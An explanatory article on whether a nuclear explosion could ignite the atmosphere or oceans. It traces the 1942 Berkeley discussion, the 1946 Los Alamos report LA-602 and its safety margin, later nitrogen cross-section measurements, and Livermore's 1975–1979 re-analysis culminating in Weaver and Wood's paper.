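# Weaver and Wood's 1979 paper on igniting the atmosphere, and the re-checking of the LA-602 safety argument

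## The fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air

Atmospheric ignition is a hypothetical catastrophe in which the heat of a nuclear explosion starts a fusion reaction that spreads through the whole atmosphere. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project raised the possibility in 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, and soon rejected it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, returned to it in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could carry a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

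By 1979, governments had been exploding nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons in 1961, without igniting the atmosphere. But each test proved only that one bomb, under one set of conditions, did not ignite the air. The general argument rested on LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who had no measurements of the reaction they most feared and recommended further work. In November 1975 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed an article that revived the old fear, and scientists at Livermore re-examined the calculation.

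Whether the physics was right is a separate question from whether the people who went ahead with the first test in July 1945 had checked it well enough by then. The second question depends on who calculated what, and when, and there is less evidence of that than the story's fame suggests.

### Berkeley, summer 1942

In the spring of 1942 the theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer was assembling a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out whether a nuclear weapon was possible. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) recalls joining it at the end of April, when bomb design was still largely theoretical. According to Seidel's *The Berkeley summer study*, Oppenheimer expanded the group in June for a summer conference whose members included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski, Felix Bloch, John Van Vleck and Richard Tolman. They agreed that a fission bomb, which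 splits heavy nuclei such as uranium, was feasible. Better numbers would have to come from experiments, so the theorists had time for other ideas.

Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This weapon, called the Super, later became the hydrogen bomb. The idea led directly to the worry that if a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the atmosphere.

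The fullest first-hand account of what followed comes from Bethe, who had worked out before the war how fusion powers the stars. The science writer John Horgan interviewed him in 1991 and printed the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a great deal of energy. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, and Teller worried about the hydrogen in the sea as well.

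Oppenheimer took the suggestion seriously and went by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. They met at Compton's holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan. In his memoir *Atomic Quest*, which Wiescher and Langanke cite, Compton recalled concluding with Oppenheimer that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not undergo a runaway reaction. Accounts differ on the date of the meeting. Philip Ball, in the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, puts it in July 1943 and says Oppenheimer set out from Los Alamos. Bethe, Seidel, and Wiescher and Langanke all place the scare in the summer of 1942, when the Los Alamos laboratory did not yet exist.

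While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe worked on the problem. He asked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan. He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer when he returned. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said that he had never believed in the danger and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the same assumptions as very conservative, meaning that Teller had leaned towards danger wherever he was unsure. The two descriptions are compatible, because guesses that lean towards danger will look unjustified to someone who replaces them with physics.

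The story has also become neater over time. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, paraphrases it as Bethe going away and coming back an hour later to say "rubbish", but Bethe's own transcript does not mention the hour.

### What existed on paper before the first test

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months later and a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It therefore cannot have been the safety case for the test, though popular accounts often reverse the order, and some have Teller and Konopinski presenting the report six months before Trinity. At most, it is a later and fuller version of wartime reasoning. Outsiders could not read it until it was declassified, in 1973 according to most accounts and in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

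There are references to an unpublished 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller, which would be the closest thing to a wartime record of the calculation. The best substitute is the technical history of Los Alamos by David Hawkins, the project's official historian, which Nautilus dates to 1947. Hawkins wrote that the question received "the most careful attention" early in the project. The physicists assumed that only the most energetic reactions would occur, and at the highest rates theory allowed. Even so, they found that energy loss exceeded energy production at any temperature, and that at 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Hawkins's account is strong evidence that the physicists did a real calculation before the Trinity test in July 1945, but weaker evidence for the factor of 60, because he wrote after the war,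 at about the time of LA-602, and may have drawn on its results.

Teller wrote about the risk closer to the event, in a letter to Enrico Fermi dated 31 October 1945, three months after Trinity. Responding to doubts about the Super, he denied that it could ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions of that time rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He had a motive for saying so, since greater doubt about the first test made his confidence about the Super look better founded. Still, he had helped write the safety argument, and he was describing it as less secure than he would have liked.

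The remaining evidence is recollection, and the accounts disagree about how much worry remained. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and that his only fear that morning was that the initiator, a component he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. He credited Konopinski with "much better calculations" than his own, done at Los Alamos, but he discussed these together with the later papers, so his account does not show how far Konopinski had got by July 1945. Seidel writes that the worry was "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test". Fermi offered bets at the test site on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve tension. James Conant, a senior official watching the test, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited,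 a possibility they had joked about minutes earlier.

In a comment accompanying *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the effort put into it and the concern that remained in 1945. This seems right. Bethe had spent years rebutting a magazine story that credited Compton with odds of about three in a million, and his interview opens with the words "absolute nonsense". His memory of having been certain is good evidence of what he thought, but weaker evidence of what everyone else thought. One part of his account also counts against the checking, because he said that Compton, the official to whom Oppenheimer had brought the alarm, never saw the calculations that answered it.

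A second weakness was that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that without such data the physicists could not call ignition impossible, but Bethe insisted that it was. How much the missing measurement matters depends on whether theory can set an upper limit on the unmeasured rate.

### Why nitrogen is hard to fuse

A nitrogen nucleus contains seven protons and seven neutrons. Protons are positively charged, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other, 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. The nuclear force is far stronger than this repulsion, but its range is so short that it pulls the nuclei together only when they almost touch. The energy they need to get that close is called the Coulomb barrier, and for two nitrogen nuclei it is about 8.6 MeV. An MeV is a million electronvolts, whereas burning a molecule of natural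 gas releases fewer than ten electronvolts.

If the nuclei do meet, their protons and neutrons can regroup into more tightly bound nuclei, and the surplus energy becomes the fragments' kinetic energy. The reaction that releases the most energy produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). LA-602 put the release at 17.7 MeV, about two million times what the gas molecule yields, which explains why Teller's suggestion alarmed people.

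Physicists often state temperature as an energy per particle, so the heat of a bomb can be compared directly with the barrier. A temperature of 1 keV, a thousand electronvolts, corresponds to about 11.6 million kelvin, and 1 MeV to about 11.6 billion. The residues of a fission weapon reach several tens of millions of degrees, compared with at most 5,000°C for a conventional explosive, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. The fission weapon's temperature is equivalent to a few keV, less than a thousandth of the barrier.

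Some nuclei still react, for two reasons. In any hot gas, a few particles move much faster than average. Quantum mechanics also gives a nucleus a small chance of tunnelling through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The probability of tunnelling, called the Gamow factor, falls exponentially as the charges of the two nuclei increase or their speed decreases, so it is far smaller for nitrogen than for hydrogen. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nuclei that would fuse in air at a few million degrees have energies of a few hundred keV. Few nuclei are that fast, and even those have far less energy than they would need to climb the barrier.

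Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The unit is the barn, 10^-24 square centimetres, roughly the area of a nucleus seen face on. Without a measurement, one can set an upper limit by assuming that the target is as large as the nuclei themselves and that every hit produces a reaction, ignoring the barrier. Resonances can in principle push a cross section above its geometric size, so the limit rests on physical judgement rather than proof. But it greatly overestimates the danger at bomb temperatures, and it is the kind of assumption that Hawkins described.

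### Gain against loss

Fusion reactions in the air close to a bomb, even a great many of them, are dangerous only if they spread. They spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so that it grows hotter and heats the air next to it. Otherwise the region cools, and even a reaction that began violently dies out.

The gain in each cubic centimetre per second is

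gain = ½ n² ⟨σv⟩ Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ the cross section, v the speed at which two nuclei approach each other and Q the energy that one reaction releases. The brackets mark an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature, and the half prevents each pair from counting twice. Gamow and Teller had used the same kind of average in 1938 to work out how fast stars burn.

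The main energy loss is bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air this hot is a plasma, in which heat has stripped the electrons from their nuclei. The fragments of a fusion reaction share their energy first with other nuclei and then, more slowly, with the electrons. When a nucleus deflects a fast electron, the electron emits radiation, mostly X-rays, and in air at these temperatures most of that radiation escapes from the burning region. Nitrogen's charge also increases this loss. At the same electron temperature and with the same number of nuclei, a nitrogen plasma radiates about 7³, or 343, times as much as a hydrogen plasma. The interior of a star, by contrast, can burn slowly because it is opaque, and radiation takes millions of years to escape.

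Bremsstrahlung also grows with n², because it comes from particles meeting in pairs. To a first approximation, the density of the gas therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the result depends on temperature. Once the hot region is large, it also loses energy through the inverse Compton effect, in which hot electrons give some of their energy to the light they scatter. Light tends to strike electrons before it leaves a large region, so a fireball loses heat more readily as it grows.

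Ordinary fire obeys the same rule. A match can burn down a forest because wood at several hundred degrees reacts fast enough to replace the heat it loses, so a small flame only has to bring the next piece of wood to that temperature. Fusion in air needs temperatures millions of times higher, where radiation drains energy very quickly and the Coulomb barrier still keeps most nuclei apart. It also differs from the chain reaction in uranium, which needs no heat because neutrons carry it from one nucleus to the next and, having no charge, meet no Coulomb barrier.

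The size of the bomb therefore matters less than one might expect, because a larger bomb heats more air but does not change how fast air gains and loses energy at a given temperature. If air gains energy faster than it loses it at some temperature, a big enough explosion might reach that temperature and ignite the rest of the atmosphere. If the loss is greater at every temperature, the air cools as soon as the bomb stops heating it. To rule out ignition by any bomb, the physicists had to compare the two rates across the whole range of temperatures, including temperatures far higher than any bomb they could build would produce.

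## How the 1946 Los Alamos report argued that ignition was impossible

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy by radiation, up to temperatures of about 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees. They then worked out how much air a bomb would have to heat, and what would happen to a burning front that had somehow begun to spread.

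The physicists had no measurements of the nitrogen reaction, so they made a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was questionable. If air loses energy faster than it gains it even when every doubtful number is chosen to favour ignition, the exact numbers matter much less. Had the exaggerated gain exceeded the loss, the physicists would have needed better numbers to tell whether the air could burn.

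### Exaggerating the gain

Oxygen, carbon and argon nuclei are more stable than nitrogen and release comparatively little energy when they react, so the main danger was collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke explain that nitrogen breaks up more easily than oxygen, so these collisions usually produce one light fragment and one heavy one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction produced magnesium and an alpha particle and released the full 17.7 MeV. They set aside the complete merger of two nitrogen nuclei into silicon because it is rare and its energy would escape as gamma rays, which would not keep the air hot.

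LA-602 set the cross section equal to the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns. This is consistent with the Coulomb barrier's height of 8.6 MeV. The repulsive energy between two nitrogen nuclei reaches that value when their centres are about 8.2 × 10^-13 centimetres apart, and a circle of that radius has an area of 2.1 × 10^-24 square centimetres, or 2.1 barns.

They calculated the gain in two versions. The cruder version keeps the cross section at 2 barns for every collision, however slow, as if the barrier did not exist. The more realistic version uses 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to clear the barrier, and multiplies the cross section by the Gamow factor for the rest. With the constant cross section, the gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

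gain ≈ 0.42 √Tₙ MeV per microsecond

where Tₙ is the temperature of the nuclei in MeV. The square root comes from the average speed of the nuclei, the only part of the calculation that changes with temperature. At 1 MeV, two nuclei approach each other at about 5,900 kilometres per second on average. Air contains about 4 × 10^19 nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, so a nucleus with a cross section of 2 barns would react after about 21 microseconds. Each reaction uses up two nuclei, and half of 17.7 MeV spread over 21 microseconds gives 0.42 MeV per microsecond.

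In the Gamow version, the gain is far smaller at low temperatures because almost no nuclei can get through the barrier. More of them can as the temperature rises, and at very high temperatures the two versions give the same gain.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for other reactions that might add to this gain. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but intense heating over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, whose protons could react with the nitrogen. They expected the geometric cross section for a proton and a nitrogen nucleus to be about 1 barn, half the figure they had assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. One of the two proton reactions worth considering also required nitrogen-15, a rare isotope. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they judged the steam less dangerous than the nitrogen.

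Fast fragments from one reaction could also strike other nitrogen nuclei before slowing down, and so cause further reactions directly. The physicists did have some data on these collisions. Experiments had shown that nitrogen reacts strongly with neutrons and alpha particles only at certain widely spaced energies, and even there the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn. These reactions could add little to a gain already calculated with a cross section of 2 barns.

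### Why the electrons stay colder

At moderate temperatures, the bremsstrahlung loss for each nitrogen nucleus is

loss ≈ 1.7 √Tₑ MeV per microsecond

where Tₑ is the temperature of the electrons. If electrons and nuclei were equally hot, the loss would therefore be four times the gain, even with no Coulomb barrier to slow the fusion.

The electrons stay colder than the nuclei because they are so light that fusion fragments heat them only slowly, and because they radiate away the energy they receive. They therefore radiate less than they would at the nuclei's temperature, which makes ignition easier. Assuming a single temperature would have overstated the energy lost to radiation.

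To find the electron temperature, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first fixed the temperature of the nuclei. Hotter electrons draw energy from the nuclei more slowly and radiate it faster, so at one electron temperature they gain energy as fast as they lose it. The report compares the radiation loss at that temperature with the energy gained from fusion.

The comparison also assumes that the radiation does not keep the air hot. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in, which seems to contradict this. LA-602 answers that space itself can absorb an enormous amount of energy as radiation. Even if a region were large enough to trap its own light, fusion could not supply enough energy to fill it with radiation at the temperature the reaction needs.

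By a rough calculation, burning all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 3.5 × 10^20 MeV. If that energy were trapped as radiation in the same space, its temperature would be only about 1.4 keV, thousands of times lower than the 10 MeV at which the danger was greatest.

### A margin of 1.6

The safety factor in LA-602 is the ratio of energy loss to energy gain. When it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The factor is very large at low temperatures because the barrier prevents nearly all fusion. It falls as the temperature rises, partly because more nuclei clear the barrier and partly because the electrons lag further behind the nuclei in temperature. It reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV.

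The formulas above show where this number comes from. At 10 MeV, each nitrogen nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The electrons settle at roughly 0.4 MeV, where the simple formula gives a loss of about 1.1 MeV per microsecond, slightly less than the gain. But electrons this hot move at close to the speed of light, and relativistic effects nearly double their radiation. The corrected loss is about 2.1 MeV per microsecond, or 1.6 times the gain.

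Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the fall in the safety factor "disquieting". Hawkins's factor at 3 MeV was much larger, at 60. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross section, so a true value of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have left no margin at 10 MeV. In 1946 they had good theoretical reasons to think that 2 barns was already too high, and later measurements proved them right. They still wanted a better experimental value for the cross section, even though they thought that a bomb could hardly heat air to such temperatures.

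The margin of 1.6 is also less alarming than it looks, because it applies at a temperature thousands of times higher than that of a fission bomb and already includes the exaggerated cross section and energy release. The same margin calculated from best estimates would have been much weaker evidence of safety.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

So far the argument compares rates at a given temperature but does not cover whether any bomb could produce that temperature. How energy passes from a bomb into the surrounding air is difficult to work out, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller instead calculated the smallest volume of air that could sustain the reaction, and then the energy needed to heat it.

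The hot region has a minimum size because fusion fragments carry the energy, and if they fly out before slowing down, the region cools. In ordinary air, an energetic alpha particle stops within a few tens of centimetres, mostly by giving energy to electrons. In air at 10 MeV, the electrons already move so fast that they take little energy from the alpha particle, so it travels much further. LA-602 uses a sphere with a radius of 57 metres.

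Such a sphere has a volume of about 7.8 × 10^11 cubic centimetres and contains about 3 × 10^31 nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of one and a half times that, or 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes about 5 × 10^32 MeV. The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10^26 MeV, so the bomb would have to fission about a million kilograms. Heating the electrons as well brings the total closer to 1.5 million kilograms.

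A kilogram of completely fissioned material releases roughly as much energy as the Trinity bomb, about 20 kilotons. Heating the nuclei in the sphere would thus take the energy of a million Trinity explosions. That is 20,000 megatons, or 400 times the yield of the Soviet bomb of 1961.

Even a million kilograms would be enough only if all of the bomb's energy heated the sphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most about 1% would be usable, because a fission bomb turns most of its energy into radiation. At 1%, the requirement rises to 100 million kilograms. That much uranium metal would fill more than 5,000 cubic metres, consistent with the abstract's statement that the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

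The allowance for wasted energy does not apply to every weapon. A deuterium bomb like the Super might be more dangerous for its size, because deuterium causes little bremsstrahlung, so less energy would be lost as radiation inside the bomb. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew of other effects that might reduce the energy available to heat the air, but left them out because they were unsure of them.

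Unlike the comparison of rates, the volume argument would not hold for a large enough bomb. It shows only that the bombs of 1946 were far too small. Wiescher and Langanke quote the abstract's remark that dangerous temperatures would require bombs that "greatly exceed" those then under consideration, and infer that more powerful weapons remained a potential danger. But according to the abstract, a further loss of energy would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with such bombs.

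### Why a spreading wave would go out

That further loss is the inverse Compton effect. In air of normal density, light travels some tens of metres on average before a free electron scatters it, so the effect matters only once the hot region is larger than that. The electrons then cool and draw more energy from the nuclei, which leaves less to sustain fusion.

Alpha particles would escape from a small burning region, taking energy that would otherwise heat it. In a region large enough to hold them, light would begin to take extra energy from the electrons. The safety factor of 1.6 counts only bremsstrahlung losses, so the true margin would be wider in a large region.

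Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the burning front at some distance from the bomb as a plane wave moving through the air, because any small part of the expanding sphere is nearly flat there. Light inside a thick burning layer scatters randomly from one electron to the next before it escapes. The number of collisions grows roughly with the square of the layer's thickness, so doubling the thickness gives the light about four times as many chances to take energy from the electrons.

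They estimated that the extra loss would stop the wave within a few hundred metres, which is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They accepted that their numbers might be somewhat wrong, but argued that the wave must eventually go out as long as it remained a simple plane front. This part of the argument does not depend on the size of the bomb.

### What LA-602 left open

In the abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air "impossible", but on the last page they concluded only that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. They also allowed for a "distant probability", as quoted by Kent, that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed.

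They did not describe what this might be. Their argument about scattered light assumed a plane wave, so a front of a different shape could weaken it. A different shape alone would not change the comparison of gain and loss, which applies to any small volume of hot air. That comparison would hold unless the reaction spread before the nuclei settled into the ordinary range of speeds for their temperature. Fast fragments might in principle spread it this way by reacting directly with fresh nitrogen, but the small cross sections measured for neutrons and alpha particles were evidence against this.

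LA-602 also warns that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the earth and the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. Burning all the nitrogen within 200 metres of the explosion would release about 450,000 megatons, or 9,000 times the energy of the 1961 bomb.

The argument's remaining weakness was a missing measurement. The United States had already exploded five atomic bombs when Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable".

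## How Livermore re-examined the question between 1975 and 1979

In December 1975 Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, assured the US government in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that physicists had already considered atmospheric ignition several times, "always with the same conclusion". He cited LA-602, Hans Bethe's 1946 magazine article, and a 1952 report by the physicist Gregory Breit. By then physicists had done much of the further work that LA-602 called for.

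### The checks before 1975

Bethe's article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, five months before LA-602. The US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water, and some scientists feared a chain reaction in the sea. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe about it. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination, which was milder than the phrase "absolute nonsense" he used in a 1991 interview. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the tests' commander, Admiral William Blandy, promising that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and drop the world's ships to the bottom.

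In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Breit's group to redo the calculation from first principles, using what physicists had learned since 1946. According to Alex Wellerstein's comment on Horgan's article, the group found some better ways to approach the problem but reached essentially the same conclusion. Breit's report dates from a 1952 conference at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

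Oak Ridge was also where physicists first measured the nitrogen reaction. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the experiment, the physicist Alexander Zucker had by November 1950 built a source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons. A magnetic field can steer such charged atoms, so in 1951 Zucker began building a cyclotron around his source. The cyclotron, which accelerated the atoms along a spiral path, started operating in 1952. Zucker and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the cross section for the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei and judged it too small for the atmosphere to ignite. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that it was smaller than the geometric value assumed in LA-602.

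The accounts differ on how much Zucker knew about the purpose of the work. In Y-12's version, he was settling whether the hydrogen bomb was safe to use, whereas Wiescher and Langanke report his recollection that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the numbers mattered. None of these accounts dates the nitrogen result precisely enough to show that it came before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952.

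The government declassified LA-602 and Breit's report on 2 February 1973, according to the reference list in Batzel's 1975 letter from Livermore. Wiescher and Langanke say LA-602 was declassified in 1979, but this must be wrong because Batzel's letter had already listed it as declassified.

In 1974 D. L. Hanson and colleagues published newer measurements of nitrogen collisions at energies near the Coulomb barrier of 8.6 MeV. The cross section fell at lower energies, as expected from the Gamow factor. Nitrogen nuclei in air heated by a bomb collide at a few hundred keV, where reactions are far too rare to measure, so physicists have to extrapolate down to those energies. Hanson's data supported the theory they use to do this.

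Batzel added an argument from astronomy. Stars contain nitrogen, reach high temperatures and burn for billions of years, yet astronomers have never seen the effects of an unusually large nitrogen cross section. The cross section is a property of the nuclei, so it is the same in a star as in air, even though a star is much denser and holds its heat far better.

### Dudley's article and the government's inquiry

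H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the fear in November 1975 with an article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Dudley described an accidental chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and melt the planet to its core. He repeated the odds of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton, and wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Batzel declined to clear up what he called Dudley's confusion over gravity, variable half-lives and "aether energy".

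Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but thought there were enough good reasons against it without adding a false one.

Dudley accepted some of the criticism, then gave new emphasis to another possibility, fusion between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the sea. Bernard Feld, the *Bulletin*'s editor, closed the exchange by pointing out that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. Even there, a proton takes billions of years on average to fuse with another, because one of the two has to turn into a neutron as they fuse. Deuterium already contains a neutron and fuses much more readily, but only about one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium.

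Livermore had already answered an official inquiry by the time Bethe's reply appeared. The inquiry came from F. C. Gilbert, deputy director of military application at the Energy Research and Development Administration. The agency was then in charge of American nuclear weapons, and it commissioned the re-analysis from Livermore, one of its own weapons laboratories. Batzel's reply is dated 23 December 1975, less than two months after Dudley's article.

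### Simulated explosions in air and sea

The Livermore scientists simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air that released its energy within a small fraction of a microsecond. Its yield was more than seven times that of the 1961 Soviet bomb. They also assumed a bomb much lighter for its yield than they believed anyone could build.

Weaver and Wood also exaggerated the nuclear reactions. For nitrogen collisions above the Coulomb barrier, they set the cross section at five times the geometric value, or 10 barns using LA-602's geometric value of 2 barns. Below the barrier, they kept it at 1 barn down to 5 keV, where the true value is practically zero. For every other reaction, they used cross sections ten to a thousand times larger than the measured ones. The air near the explosion still lost its heat quickly to radiation, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% of the source energy,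 or about 9 megatons.

In one respect the simulation was a harsher test than LA-602. With a cross section of 10 barns, the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV would have dropped to about 0.3, and fusion would have heated the air three times as fast as bremsstrahlung cooled it. The burning in the simulation probably died out anyway because the explosion was too small to heat enough air to such temperatures. On LA-602's figures, that would take at least 20,000 megatons, more than fifty times the energy of the simulated bomb. The simulation is therefore good evidence about any weapon people might build, but weaker evidence about an explosion of unlimited size.

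The danger in the sea came from deuterium, the hydrogen in heavy water. The scientists modelled water under high pressure containing 2% heavy water, more than a hundred times the real concentration. They used a massless 500-megaton source, so no energy went into heating the bomb's own material. Temperatures near the source fell about a hundredfold almost at once, and fusion in the water then added 0.006% of the source energy, or about 30 kilotons.

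Batzel estimated that the deuterium concentration in real seawater would have cut the extra energy by a factor of about 20,000, because deuterium nuclei fuse in pairs and the rate depends on the square of their concentration. A 500-megaton explosion would then have gained the equivalent of 1.5 tons of TNT. Even in a model sea of pure heavy water, the burning fell far short of spreading.

Batzel reported the inputs and results of these simulations but not the equations or the computer program, so Gilbert could not have had another laboratory repeat them from the letter alone.

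### Why McNally's chains die out

Livermore also had to address the physicist J. R. McNally's suggestion that burning could spread through a fusion chain reaction, in which fast particles spread the burning directly. LA-602's comparison of gain and loss does not fully cover this process. Batzel cited a private communication from McNally in 1974, the year before Dudley's article.

What McNally called "the most dangerous multiplying chain in air" included two reactions:

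nitrogen-14 + alpha particle → oxygen-17 + proton

oxygen-17 + alpha particle → neon-20 + neutron

Each of these reactions uses up an alpha particle. For the chain to continue, the protons and neutrons would have to cause other reactions that release new alpha particles, and each generation of fast particles would have to be at least as large as the last.

The measured cross sections are too small to sustain a chain reaction. Neither reaction exceeds 0.25 barns at any energy measured, and Batzel put the value that a chain would need at more than ten times as much. At 0.25 barns, an alpha particle would have to travel about a kilometre through air of normal density, on average, before reacting with a nitrogen nucleus. It stops within a few tens of centimetres, so fewer than one in a thousand would react. Other reactions also absorb the fast particles without replacing them.

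A chain is more likely to grow in very hot air, where alpha particles travel further, so the Livermore scientists also calculated the chains at temperatures of several MeV. They allowed the nuclei and electrons any distribution of speeds, instead of assuming that collisions had already produced the usual distribution for their temperature. Even with the highest reaction rates they considered physically plausible, the chains did not grow. Fusion released far less energy than the scientists had put in, and radiation rapidly cooled the material. This result largely closed the gap in LA-602.

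For the chain calculations, Batzel cited a paper by Lowell Wood and Thomas Weaver that was still "in preparation".

### From simulations to necessary conditions

The paper appeared in *Physical Review A* in July 1979 with a slightly different title from the draft's. "Conditions" became "necessary conditions", and "thermonuclear" detonation waves, meaning waves driven by heat, became "nuclear" detonation waves, a term that also covers chain reactions.

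*Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* deals with atmospheres that have plane symmetry, such as a thin layer of gas or liquid around a planet or star. The burning front is flat, as in LA-602. A flat front is easier to sustain than a strongly curved one because an expanding sphere must always heat a larger layer than the one that just burned.

Weaver and Wood distinguished two classes of wave by comparing the temperature of the plasma with that of the radiation inside it. The two temperatures are similar in one class, while the plasma is much hotter in the other. Plasma much colder than intense radiation around it would not stay that way, because the radiation would heat it.

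When the temperatures are similar, fusion has to heat the radiation as well as the plasma. The low temperature limit that trapped radiation sets in air therefore applies, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Burning all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air releases about 5.7 × 10^14 erg, as much as 14 kilograms of TNT. The energy of trapped radiation in each cubic centimetre is

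u = aT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin and a is a constant, 7.57 × 10^-15 erg per cubic centimetre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting u equal to the energy released gives

T = (5.7 × 10^14 / 7.57 × 10^-15)^(1/4) ≈ 1.66 × 10^7 kelvin

which is about 1.4 keV, slightly hotter than the centre of the Sun. The nuclei and electrons at that temperature hold only about 0.2% of the energy, so leaving them out makes almost no difference. Batzel's letter has a matching estimate, less than 1.5 keV with over 99% of the energy in radiation.

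The Coulomb barrier is about 6,000 times higher than 1.4 keV, so nitrogen hardly fuses at this temperature. Even if air burned completely, it would still be too cold to ignite the air next to it. A bigger bomb would not change this, because the energy available in each cubic centimetre depends on the air, not the bomb. Errors in the numbers would not matter much either, because the temperature rises only with the fourth root of the energy, so a hundred times as much energy would make the air about three times as hot.

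A wave can avoid this limit only if its plasma stays much hotter than its radiation, which puts it in Weaver and Wood's other class. Fusion then has to supply energy faster than the electrons lose it, the same condition that LA-602 examined. Batzel had written that air would not meet this condition at any plausible temperature, even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the most reactive fusion fuel known.

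Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions that either class of wave would need to travel an arbitrarily great distance, and assessed how much fusion chain reactions could contribute. They used these conditions to conclude that neither air nor sea could carry a detonation. A simulation in which the reaction dies out shows only that one explosion was not enough in one medium, and a larger one might have been. If the medium fails a necessary condition for spreading, no bomb of any size or design could start a wave that keeps spreading through it.

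In his comment on Horgan's article, Wellerstein writes that the Livermore scientists found only one way to ignite an ocean, which was to give it twenty times its actual deuterium and set off an enormous explosion in it. He puts the energy at 200 million megatons, but the figure in the paper is 2 × 10^7, or 20 million, which is 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 bomb. Such an ocean would contain one deuterium atom for every 300 or so of hydrogen. The model sea of 1975 had about six times as much deuterium as that, yet it did not ignite, presumably because 500 megatons was far too little. Someone relying on the simulation alone might have concluded that a sea with 2% heavy water was safe from any explosion.

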